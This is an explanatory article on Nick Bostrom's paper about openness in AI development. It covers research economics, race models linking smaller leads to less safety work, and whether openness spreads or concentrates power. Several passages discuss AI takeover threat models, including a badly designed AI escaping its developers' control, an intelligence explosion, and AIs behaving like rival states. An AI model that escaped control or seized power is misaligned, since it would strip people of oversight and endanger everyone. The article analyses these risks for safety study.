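# Nick Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017)

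## What did the paper ask, and what did it say about the near term?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what would happen if developers of artificial intelligence shared more of their work. Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that studied large-scale risks to humanity. The paper is mainly about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in practically all fields, which was also the subject of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The opening pages cover the nearer future, where his argument is largely economic and mostly favours openness.

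Bostrom finished the text in April 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, and the institute issued it as Technical Report 2016-1 (cited as Bostrom 2016). By 4 May, the publisher O'Reilly had linked to it in a reading list, *Four short links* (2016). The peer-reviewed journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper in November 2016, put it online in February 2017 and printed it that May (volume 8, issue 2, pages 135–148; cited as Bostrom 2017). The journal's PDF has "2019" in its page headers because of an August 2019 correction that added a funding statement. The near-term argument is almost word for word the same in both versions.

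### The setting in 2015 and 2016

On 11 December 2015 a group of researchers and Silicon Valley investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, who co-chaired it with Elon Musk, went further and told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

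This differed less from existing practice than it sounded. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and all four companies had released open-source machine learning platforms. Bostrom called this a "high but not maximal degree of openness". Fortune (2015), reporting the launch, said the difference was motive, because companies often shared their research in papers but commercial interests guided what they worked on.

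Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published an objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test his for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests gives Dr. Amoral an advantage of years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but if they publish their discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them too. Alexander treated openness as a trade-off. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness stops anyone from gaining too much power as the sole owner of an advanced system, but if AI improves in a sudden leap and is hard to control, openness lets the most careless developer set the pace. He thought the benefit was far too small to justify the risk.

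On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Alexander's essay to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted the exchange in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) answered Alexander with a call for open-source AI and for public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) counted Bostrom's paper as part of the same year-long argument and noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed among themselves about it.

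Bostrom had ties to DeepMind. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments, and researchers from his institute were meeting DeepMind's every week. He thanks none of the founders whom OpenAI named in its launch post. Hassabis, at least, had already taken a side, though none of this is an argument against anything in the paper.

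### The question and its terms

Bostrom asked how somewhat more openness than existed at the time would affect the long-term impacts of AI, and whether society should expect that effect to be good. He did not compare total openness with total secrecy, or advise laboratories on their own interests. He set aside as tactical the benefits a lab may get from publishing, such as easier recruiting, a way to measure its research against outside work, and prestige. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question and called his own analysis preliminary.

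Unless he specifies otherwise, "openness" means releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain as promptly as is practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. But a laboratory has other things it could share, and Bostrom therefore describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A vector here is just a list of separate quantities, one for each kind of thing shared:

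- scientific ideas and algorithms;
- source code;
- data;
- safety techniques;
- capabilities, meaning what the lab's systems can do and what it expects them to do next;
- goals, along with the lab's plans and the way it governs itself.

A lab could publish every algorithm and hide its plans, or do the reverse. Even the most open lab of 2016 could have been more open: Bostrom imagines always-on webcams and microphones that would let outsiders follow management meetings. He regards data as much like code, except that sharing it can invade users' privacy and many data sets are useful for only one application. The paper has no separate entry for the numerical parameters of a trained model, which became the most contested subject in later arguments about openness.

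Bostrom separates the dimensions of openness because he expects them to have different effects. Sharing safety techniques and goals seems good to him in nearly every respect. He worries more about sharing science and code, which could leave competitors closer together in a race to build superintelligence.

Bostrom judges the long-term effects of openness by how they bear on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by such AI use it for the common good. If a dictator had a perfectly obedient AI, the control problem would be solved but the political problem would remain. Both problems involve existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

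How much that risk matters depends on whose well-being counts. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, gives people alive now strong priority over possible future generations. Almost 1 per cent of them die each year, so if superintelligence could greatly cut the death rate, even a modest delay would be very bad. An impersonal view counts well-being equally whenever it occurs and whoever has it. On that view, a few years' delay matters little compared with the possible loss of the whole future, so the sensible aim is to reduce existential risk. The two views have different implications for the long term, but the near-term analysis does not require choosing between them.

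### Does openness speed progress?

Bostrom splits the near-term issue into two steps, first whether openness makes AI develop and spread faster, and then whether faster is better.

Software and knowledge are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If developers give away techniques that already exist, more people use them at very little extra cost. Bostrom expected the gain to be small because so much was already public.

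Over the medium term, which is long enough for new research to reach practical use, the incentive to do the research also matters. Bostrom draws on a line of economic thought that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter. Once an idea exists, society does best if everyone can use it for the cost of copying it, which is close to nothing. But a firm that expects to earn nothing from its ideas has less reason to fund them. Monopoly profits raise the price of current products but help finance later inventions, so a measure that removes those profits makes existing ideas cheaper to use but leads to some loss of later innovation.

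How much openness discourages research depends on which incentives remain when firms can no longer keep secrets, and Bostrom finds several. Firms do original research partly to maintain what economists call absorptive capacity, their staff's ability to understand and use other people's research. Inventors also get a head start even after they publish, because copying takes time and effort. A third incentive comes from complementary assets, which are things a firm owns that become more valuable when the idea spreads. A mining company with a new extraction technique can profit from its own previously inaccessible ore even if its rivals use the technique too, and a software firm can give away a program and sell technical support.

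The last incentive comes from researchers, who benefit from publishing because it shows their skill to future employers. The most capable young people have the most to gain from this, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to let them publish. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made a similar point in an email about Alexander's essay, which Internal Tech Emails reprinted. In a passage that OpenAI (2024) later published itself, he expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. But he thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

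Later economic research supports parts of this list and complicates others. In *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, Jovanovic and Wang (2025) start from evidence that patents do not effectively protect most innovations. In their model, calibrated to 18 American industries, innovators without such protection recover their investment through their head start over competitors. They also find that lengthening the head start by slowing the spread of ideas makes society worse off. For Bostrom's argument, this means that the head start is a real incentive, but that the prompt release of working code, which is what he means by openness, shortens it.

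Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied companies that release AI models for others to build on. They preliminarily estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half the immediate costs. They explain the gap by what a company learns from outside developers, which improves its next model and attracts more users. Bostrom did not list this incentive, though it resembles his point about complementary assets. Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose sensibly how open to be, and they infer the long-run value of openness from the costs that immediate benefits don't cover, so their method cannot show that the companies judged correctly.

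Bostrom also weighs the loss of monopoly profits against some savings. Innovators would no longer have to negotiate over other people's patents, and researchers in different organisations would duplicate less of each other's work. He does not think anyone can say in general whether these savings outweigh the lost profits, because the answer depends on how the openness comes about.

If a law or a strong professional norm pushed every developer to be more open, they would all expect lower profits from new ideas and might spend less on research. The effect on the speed of progress is ambiguous. Society could still be better off if progress slowed slightly, because existing technology would be cheaper and spread faster, but the harm from a large slowdown would plausibly outweigh those gains.

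Bostrom thinks a single laboratory would probably speed up progress if it chose, perhaps for altruistic reasons, to be more open than is good for its profits. Others would benefit from what it shared, and no rule would have changed what other firms can earn from secrecy. He assumes that the money the lab gives up would otherwise have been spent on consumption that doesn't affect technology.

Bostrom himself gives a counterexample, a growth model that the economist Gilles Saint-Paul published in 2003. In the working-paper version, *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002), firms invent new goods and sell them above production cost, which pays for their research. Philanthropists also invent goods but give the designs away. Their inventions use up no resources, and every new good makes the next one cheaper to invent, so growth rises in the short run. But consumers move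 part of their spending to the cheaper goods made from free designs, profits on the others fall, and firms cut research. In the long run, the inventions that firms no longer make can outnumber the free ones.

Whether they do depends on how profitable the commercial sector is. Let μ be the price of a commercial good divided by its production cost. For a small amount of free invention to raise long-run growth, it must at least be true that

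μ + μ^(−μ/(μ−1)) > 2.

The left side is just under 2 at μ = 1.7 and just over 2 at μ = 1.8, so free invention always lowers long-run growth in this model when markups are below 70 per cent. Welfare does better than growth because people value the early gains more than the later losses, but Saint-Paul found that it also falls for a wide range of parameter values.

This result may not carry over well to AI research. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing, so software markups can be well above 70 per cent, where the model no longer guarantees harm. The free inventions in the model are also finished goods that compete for customers. Bostrom guesses that voluntary openness probably speeds progress if the work is theoretical or improves methods of production, but he is less confident about a free product that competes directly with commercial ones. Saint-Paul's mechanism therefore matters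 more when a lab's release resembles a product. Jamison and Yu cite a related 2025 model of AI companies, in which released knowledge strengthens rivals and may reduce both investment and welfare.

### Is faster progress good?

Bostrom's case for answering yes is broad but not very detailed. He points to uses in transport, health care, science and other fields. Road accidents killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year, and automated vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. A McKinsey report estimated that AI-related technologies would have a yearly economic impact of several trillion dollars by 2025, though he notes that the figure covers sectors where other technologies contribute to the impact.

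Bostrom then turns to the dangers. Autonomous weapons might start arms races or make it easier for states to go to war. Governments could use face recognition and data mining to find and suppress dissidents. Running essential services on complex autonomous systems exposes a society to new kinds of accident and attack. He allows an exception to openness when a release would mainly serve one of these uses, such as code for autonomous weapons. Such exceptions rarely apply to basic research, because hospitals and secret police can use the same general learning algorithm.

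These dangers don't change Bostrom's verdict, because for each one he can imagine a benefit that seems to him at least as likely. Automated weapons might kill fewer bystanders, better surveillance might suppress crime and terrorism, and better data analysis might detect systemic risks. He doesn't estimate the size of the dangers or the benefits, and some readers will find the argument too quick. He recommends that policymakers keep watch on these areas.

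Bostrom sees no clear sign that near-term AI differs from earlier automation in its effect on jobs, and industrialisation made later generations far better off after imposing great burdens on many people. He suggests that anyone who expects a net loss from AI would seem committed to the "generally luddite position" that perhaps most current technological development does harm. That does not follow, because someone could welcome most technologies and still think that machines that take over thinking will affect workers differently from machines that took over weaving. Bostrom is more careful about inequality, noting that free software helps people with little money but has tended to suit technically skilled users best.

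Bostrom concludes that in the near term, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". For the medium term, he thinks laboratories would probably do some net good by voluntarily becoming a little more open about basic research and production methods, but that much else is uncertain.

Bostrom says his medium-term optimism rests largely on extrapolation from past technological progress and economic growth. That is a reasonable starting point if AI behaves like earlier technologies. But the rest of his paper concerns AI that would not, and he gives no date at which we should stop extrapolating from the past. He defines the medium term only as long enough for new research to reach practical use, so it gets shorter as research gets faster.

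## Would openness make the race to superintelligence less safe?

Bostrom considers three long-term effects of openness. It could bring superintelligence sooner, tighten the race to build it, and let more outsiders take part in the work. He thinks the timing matters least. His main worry is that a close race would leave the leading developer no time to work on safety.

### The effect of speed

If superintelligence arrives sooner, more people now alive will live to benefit from it. It might also protect humanity earlier from other existential risks, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. But there would be less time to do safety research and to improve institutions and methods of international coordination. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open whatever the labs decide, so extra openness would speed it up less than the rest of AI research, and safety could fall behind.

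Bostrom judges the overall effect of faster AI development to be good on a person-affecting view and uncertain on an impersonal one. He calls the effect weak on both views, because a little more openness would probably not change the date of superintelligence much. Yet in his conclusion, he treats acceleration as "an especially important consideration" for anyone who gives strong priority to people alive now. These claims are compatible because, on that view, even a small change in the date matters a great deal.

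Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the person-affecting view and left the impersonal one for later work. His simplest model compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, if it cures ageing and the launch doesn't kill everyone. If x is the chance that it does, launching raises life expectancy when

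(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

A fuller version lets developers choose when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the complete system exists, because researchers can then test it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. But a developer can pause only if its rivals also wait or are far enough behind. So even on the view that most favours speed, it matters whether openness would prevent that pause.

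### Shorter leads

If developers share their algorithms, or even their source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expects an open race to have more developers near the front and a smaller lead for whoever is first.

A lead helps with safety because it lets a developer pause for safety work before its rival catches up. Some control methods may depend on the details of the system, so they can't be invented or installed until the rest of the AI is finished. Bostrom gives the example of control work that takes six months. A developer nine months ahead could do that work and still finish three months before its rival. A developer two months ahead would finish four months after its rival, which might have skipped the work.

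A developer with a long lead can also accept worse performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A frontrunner whose rivals are far behind could use the slow system until someone finds a better control method, or until governments and developers agree to keep unsafe systems out of use. But if a rival were close behind, the frontrunner would lose its lead as soon as it accepted the slower speed.

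More competitors would also increase the risk, because it takes only one careless team to cause a disaster. If each team had an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27 per cent with three teams and 65 per cent with ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

How much openness shortens a lead depends on where the lead came from and when the lab publishes. A coalition with far more computing power than anyone else could publish its algorithms and stay ahead. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much of a typical lead comes from secret ideas. If superintelligence is far off, what a lab releases today will probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so a lab might publish now and stop later, as Sutskever expected OpenAI to do. Bostrom points out that a lab that keeps the option to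 stop can't credibly promise to share advanced AI.

### What outsiders could add

Openness could also make AI safer by letting outside experts examine it. But Bostrom points out that outsiders could use the same access to make a system more powerful, so access helps only if it improves safety more than capability.

Bostrom suggests two reasons why opening AI development to outsiders might improve safety. First, outsiders don't share the development team's groupthink. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities, because they get frequent, objective feedback on its abilities. He compares this with the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which flu researchers debated epidemiologists from a neighbouring field. Second, outsiders may care more about safety, because everyone benefits from it, while the profits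 from a more powerful system go to the developer.

Neither reason is certain to hold. Outside programmers may prefer to work on capability rather than safety because it is more fun or shows off their skill. Outsiders might also care less about safety than the staff of an unusually conscientious lab do, though Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are unusually conscientious. He offers all of this as speculation and cites no measurements.

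A lab can get much of this outside help without publishing everything. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition matters because an explanation of how to control a system may also reveal how the system works.

Even with the proviso, "unambiguously" is too strong. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states racing to deploy a risky technology and found that the states can respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a milder version of this effect among three competing labs. He took his baseline, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from an outside scenario, so the numbers are only illustrative. If safety research became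 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63 per cent, but because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Sharing safety methods still helps in this case, but less than it would if the labs didn't speed up.

Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects. If people outside the labs know what AI can do and what is coming, they can plan for it and put more money into safety when the danger is greatest. But in one simple model, which he mentions in a note, more knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

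### Should rivals know where they stand?

That model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

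A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

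s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety that this allows, so halving its lead halves its safety, unless the lead is large enough for complete safety. The model is the argument about leads in mathematical form. It isn't independent support, because Bostrom helped write the model and because he and his co-authors assumed that less safety means more speed.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains 1/μ in its chance of winning for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that is more than 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

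| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk here. More teams generally raise it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if teams already know their own capabilities, also knowing the others' can make the race safer, as it does when enmity is one half.

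In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that teams didn't know their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers that constantly test their models now have a measure of theirs, so the question is whether they should also know about their rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), for states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drastically cut safety. On balance, public information was less risky than private information unless the race was highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extremely decisive race, in which the highest score always wins.

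Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, give another reason for openness about capabilities. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a disaster would end both their profits. When the risk is high enough, selfish firms can hold each other to a safe pace, because each can see whether the other is speeding up and respond. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Together, these later models are more favourable to openness about capabilities than the one Bostrom cited.

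Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can sometimes be safer than an uneven one, though they don't show that it is safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is weak, the trailing rival holds back until it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous, as Bostrom expected. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing one is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In that case, openness that closed the gap could make the race safer.

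### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, a safe move took the company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

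A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People played unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. When the players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would play unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

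The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't assign the leads. Players got ahead or fell behind through their own earlier choices, so a player's position may reflect how that player tended to play.

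The experiment is relevant to Bostrom's argument because it gives some reason to think that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. But it can't show what effect openness has, because every player could always see their rival's moves and progress. Each race also had only two players, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster with superintelligence would hurt everyone.

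### Openness as a move in the race

Bostrom asks how openness would affect a race, but competitors also choose openness because of the race. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel modelled that choice in *Why Open Source?* (2026). In their model, a developer that releases its work gains from outside contributions and a better reputation, while its rivals gain from using the work. Each developer cares only about its position relative to its best competitor, so it releases its work when it would gain more than that competitor.

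Suppose a developer well behind the leader would gain 3 units of progress by releasing its work. The leader may learn little from the release and gain only 1, so the gap narrows by 2. If the leader released its own work, it might also gain 3 but give its nearest rival 5. That would shrink its lead by 2, so it would keep the work secret. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are behind have more reason to be open.

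Under the model's assumptions, a leader who cares only about winning never publishes anything that would shorten its lead. The danger Bostrom describes would then come from leaders who publish for other reasons, such as altruism, recruitment or a legal duty, and from followers who use openness to catch up. The model doesn't include choices about safety, so it can't predict how dangerous the resulting race would be.

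Unlike Bostrom, Gan concludes that openness would slow the race in one extreme case, where every lab publishes every finding immediately. In his model, labs that keep their findings private race because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With full openness, all labs would advance together, so none could get ahead and each would bear the whole danger of its own research. They would therefore slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly.

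In his illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. At the joint pace, the same progress takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. But labs would then spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and it is hard to imagine any of them accepting that.

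The two conclusions differ because Bostrom's developers run separate projects, and one of them can still win. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of his ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what is published. Partial openness could therefore leave a lab with a short lead still worth racing for, which is the case that worried Bostrom.

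Labs or states could also share discoveries conditionally. Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader can sometimes reduce risk by giving some discoveries to a competitor that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A leader that releases its discoveries publicly loses this bargaining power, because the competitor gets them even if it pursues the technology.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

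In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow capability research so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Bostrom had already described the obstacle, which is that a lab that slows down may lose its lead to a rival.

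On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In his model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

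The executives' statements are limited evidence for Bostrom's argument, because a company that doesn't want to slow down has an interest in blaming its rivals. The statements also concern a race in which most of the leading developers keep the code of their strongest models private. A race can evidently become close without openness in Bostrom's sense, the prompt release of code.

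## Would openness spread power or concentrate it?

A close race leaves less time for safety work, but it also makes it harder for one developer to gain all the power. OpenAI's founders gave this second effect as a main reason for their project. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no person or small group could have "AI superpower".

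The founders wrote much the same in private emails, reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that he wanted general AI to serve "individual empowerment", and that a distributed future seemed the safest. Musk later complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Yet Altman's June email also proposed leaving some decisions to a small group. A board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.

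Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of advanced AI, and more likely that many people's preferences influence the future. How valuable that is depends on what one expects of the group that would otherwise win. He adds that people alive now have a self-interested reason to want the benefits shared widely. A future civilisation might have such vast resources that getting a small share rather than nothing would matter far more to a person than getting a large share rather than a small one.

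### Computing power or a last idea

Even without a monopoly, some people would have much more influence than others. Bostrom therefore asks how openness would affect the status quo powers, meaning the governments, elites and publics that hold wealth and power before advanced AI arrives.

If every developer has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Many countries have some of it, anyone with money can buy it, and governments can partly control it. Bostrom thinks a single company is more likely to make a decisive algorithmic breakthrough than to acquire most of the world's computers. Shared algorithms would tie influence over the future more closely to existing wealth and political power. That favours openness for anyone who trusts existing governments and publics more than whichever laboratory happens to make the breakthrough. It fits less well with Musk's hope, because people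 with little money today would get little of the new power.

The effect can reverse if the hardware is already good enough and only ideas are missing. A closed project must make every discovery itself, which favours large teams. In an open field, a small group can start from everyone else's discoveries and add the last one. Bostrom illustrates this in a note, with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each arrives independently at rate r per researcher-year. After y years, a lone researcher has any given idea with probability

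p = 1 − e^(−ry),

and a group of n researchers has it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny).

Success requires all k ideas, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

Suppose one researcher would need 1,000 years on average to find a given idea, so r = 0.001, and a lone researcher and a team of ten each work for ten years.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
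|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 times |
| 2 | 0.0099% | 0.91% | 91 times |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.086% | 875 times |

If others publish two of the three ideas, the lone researcher's chance of success rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The team is still more likely to succeed than any one person, but it loses its advantage over ten people working separately. With one idea missing, the team has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding it, the same as the chance that at least one of the ten does. With all three missing, the team is about 87 times as likely to succeed as any of the ten working separately are between them.

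These large advantages depend on ideas being rare. At r = 0.1, a lone researcher has a 63 per cent chance of finding a given idea within ten years, and the team's advantage when three ideas are missing is only about fourfold. The model also leaves out computing costs, differences in talent and the difficulties of working in a large group. It treats ideas as independent, although one discovery often leads to the next, and it gives the chance of success by a deadline rather than the chance of being first.

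The last idea also brings lasting power only if its finder can use it before anyone copies it. Bostrom is thinking of a case where enough hardware already exists and a final invention sets off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities. In that case, openness would make it more likely that a small group would capture power, the opposite of what Musk wanted.

Bostrom thought it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, and OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about it. Ilya Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that the field couldn't build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that massive computing clusters helped but mattered less. By early 2017, according to OpenAI, its leaders had realised that general AI would take vast quantities of computing power and billions of dollars a year. If their later view is right, publishing algorithms helps whoever can pay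 for the hardware more than it helps a lone researcher.

A government might also take over the leading projects. Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make a takeover easier, because officials could see when and where to intervene. Openness about science and code would make one harder, since it spreads development across many countries and leaves less for any one government to seize. He doesn't say whether a takeover would be good, because that depends on who would control the AI otherwise.

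### One coordinated world or several rivals

Bostrom distinguishes capture by a small group from the formation of a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a worldwide dictatorship or a democratic world federation. Openness seems to make both capture and a singleton less likely, and someone could welcome one effect and regret the other.

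Bostrom regrets the loss of the singleton because he fears a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and no one coordinates them. He fears this partly because some future technology may favour attack over defence. He imagines that engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. With enough independent actors, one of them would eventually release it, whether by accident, in a war, through attempted blackmail or out of a wish to end the world. Even if biology does not turn out this way, superintelligent AI could invent many other technologies, and just one that favoured attack this strongly would create the same danger.

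His other reason concerns digital minds, meaning software whose welfare matters. If a digital worker costs $1 an hour in electricity and hardware and earns $3, its owner and every competitor gain by making copies. As copies multiply, their earnings fall towards $1, and each must work as hard as it can to cover its own cost. A country that protected digital workers would lose business to countries that didn't, and software can move abroad much more easily than people can. Bostrom doesn't claim to know where this would end, but he doubts that the programs best at surviving such competition would also have the best lives.

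Both arguments assume that the independent actors fail to reach and enforce an agreement. Bostrom thinks agreement may be easier if fewer actors have advanced AI at the start, so he counts openness as a danger here. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) add that one possible response to coordination failure is to prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage. That actor could, if necessary, use it to stabilise the world, for instance by taking control of a dangerous technology or by monitoring everyone who might deploy it.

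An actor with that much power could also use it to stop anyone from opposing its rule. Dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but obedient AI could replace them. Solving the control problem would then make it harder to prevent tyranny. A permanent tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standard, since it might permanently destroy humanity's potential. Concentrated and dispersed power therefore both carry existential risk, and a singleton isn't the safe option merely because it prevents wars.

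*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also calls the dangers of a single organisation controlling general AI substantial and underexplored, though it lists constant takeover attempts and coordination failures among the risks of a multipolar world. *The Polarity Problem* goes further and suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity. *What is an AI singleton?* gives the standard answer, a trade-off in which wide access increases misuse by the public and narrow control increases misuse by those in control.

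Bostrom concludes that, for someone who wants to minimise existential risk, the net effect of openness on the political problem "seems to be negative". His conclusion depends heavily on how likely a singleton is to be a good one, which he doesn't estimate. The singleton that secrecy makes more likely would probably grow out of one laboratory's or one state's lead. It might choose to share power, but nobody could force it to. The definition of a singleton allows for a democratic one, but that isn't evidence of how likely a democratic one is.

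### Would many AIs check one another?

Some supporters of openness hoped that having many AIs would offer protection if one of them went wrong. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, drafted an answer for Wired in March 2016 that made this argument. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

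Bostrom finds the argument that many AIs would keep one another in check "quite problematic". AIs that restrain one another would not necessarily protect people, just as competition among many modern humans did little for the other hominid species. The balance might also end when one AI or coalition makes a breakthrough. And AIs might interact in ways nobody foresaw, as much simpler trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

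Bostrom also describes a more favourable scenario, in which different developers give their AIs different goals, no AI is strong enough to seize control, and the AIs compete for human customers as companies do. But companies compete peacefully partly because a state enforces the law. Bostrom suggests that without a state strong enough to police the AIs, a better comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the stronger states and human populations as small principalities looking for a protector.

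Openness may also weaken the check it is supposed to provide. If laboratories build on the same published code, their AIs may share a flaw and fail together. Because openness could increase the number of AIs while making them more alike, Bostrom calls its effect on diversity ambiguous.

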